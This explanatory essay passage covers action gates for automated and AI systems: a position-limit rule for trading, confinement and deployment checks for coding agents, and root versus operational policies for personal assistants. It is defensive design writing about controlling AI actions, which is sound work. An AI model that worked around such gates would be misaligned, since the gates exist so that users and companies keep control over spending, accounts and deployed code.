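A trading system has equally clear numbers, but stopping it is less simple. A rule that blocks every order once a position exceeds its limit would also block the sales that bring the position back down. Let p be the current position in a stock, in dollars, and q the new order, with sales as negative numbers. For a limit L, a better rule is:

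allow the order if |p + q| ≤ L or |p + q| < |p|

Suppose the limit is $2 million and a rise in the share price has pushed the position to $3 million. The gate allows a sale of $500,000 because it brings the position closer to the limit, even though the remaining $2.5 million is still above it. The gate blocks any purchase. It also blocks a sale of $7 million, which would leave the firm owing $4 million in shares it doesn't have. This rule works for one stock at a time. If the firm buys shares and sells a related contract to offset the risk, blocking only the sale leaves the firm more exposed than before it placed either order. To account for this, a gate needs a model of how prices move together.

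A coding agent is easy to confine while it works. A gate can limit it to one folder and a few websites, and the developer can restore earlier versions of its files. But the agent's output is a program, so a mistake that looks harmless in the folder may later run on a company's servers, with access the agent never had. The company therefore needs a second gate at deployment. Fixed rules at that gate can require that the tests pass and that someone other than the agent approves the change, but they can't establish that the code has no security holes.

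The open-ended personal assistant is the hardest case because its user may ask for anything from a birthday present to help with a divorce, and the same email can be welcome on one day and disastrous on another. No rule-writer can list all the harmful actions, and users are unlikely to try to list them themselves. Coding agents and personal assistants also don't usually count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act generally doesn't require even a stop button for them.

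A few limits still make sense for nearly everyone, such as a cap on spending and a ban on changing the user's passwords. Wu and colleagues' specification suits such limits because its *root policy* sets basic rules, and its *operational policy* can add conditions to them but never remove any. The company that sells the assistant could write the root policy, and each user could write the operational policy. When a rule requires proof of, for example, the user's consent to a large purchase, the gate refuses if that proof is missing, expired or contradictory.

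Such a gate would stop the assistant from emptying a bank account but not from sending a cruel reply to an old friend. So for most of what a personal assistant does, the user still depends on the model's training and on reading messages before they go out.
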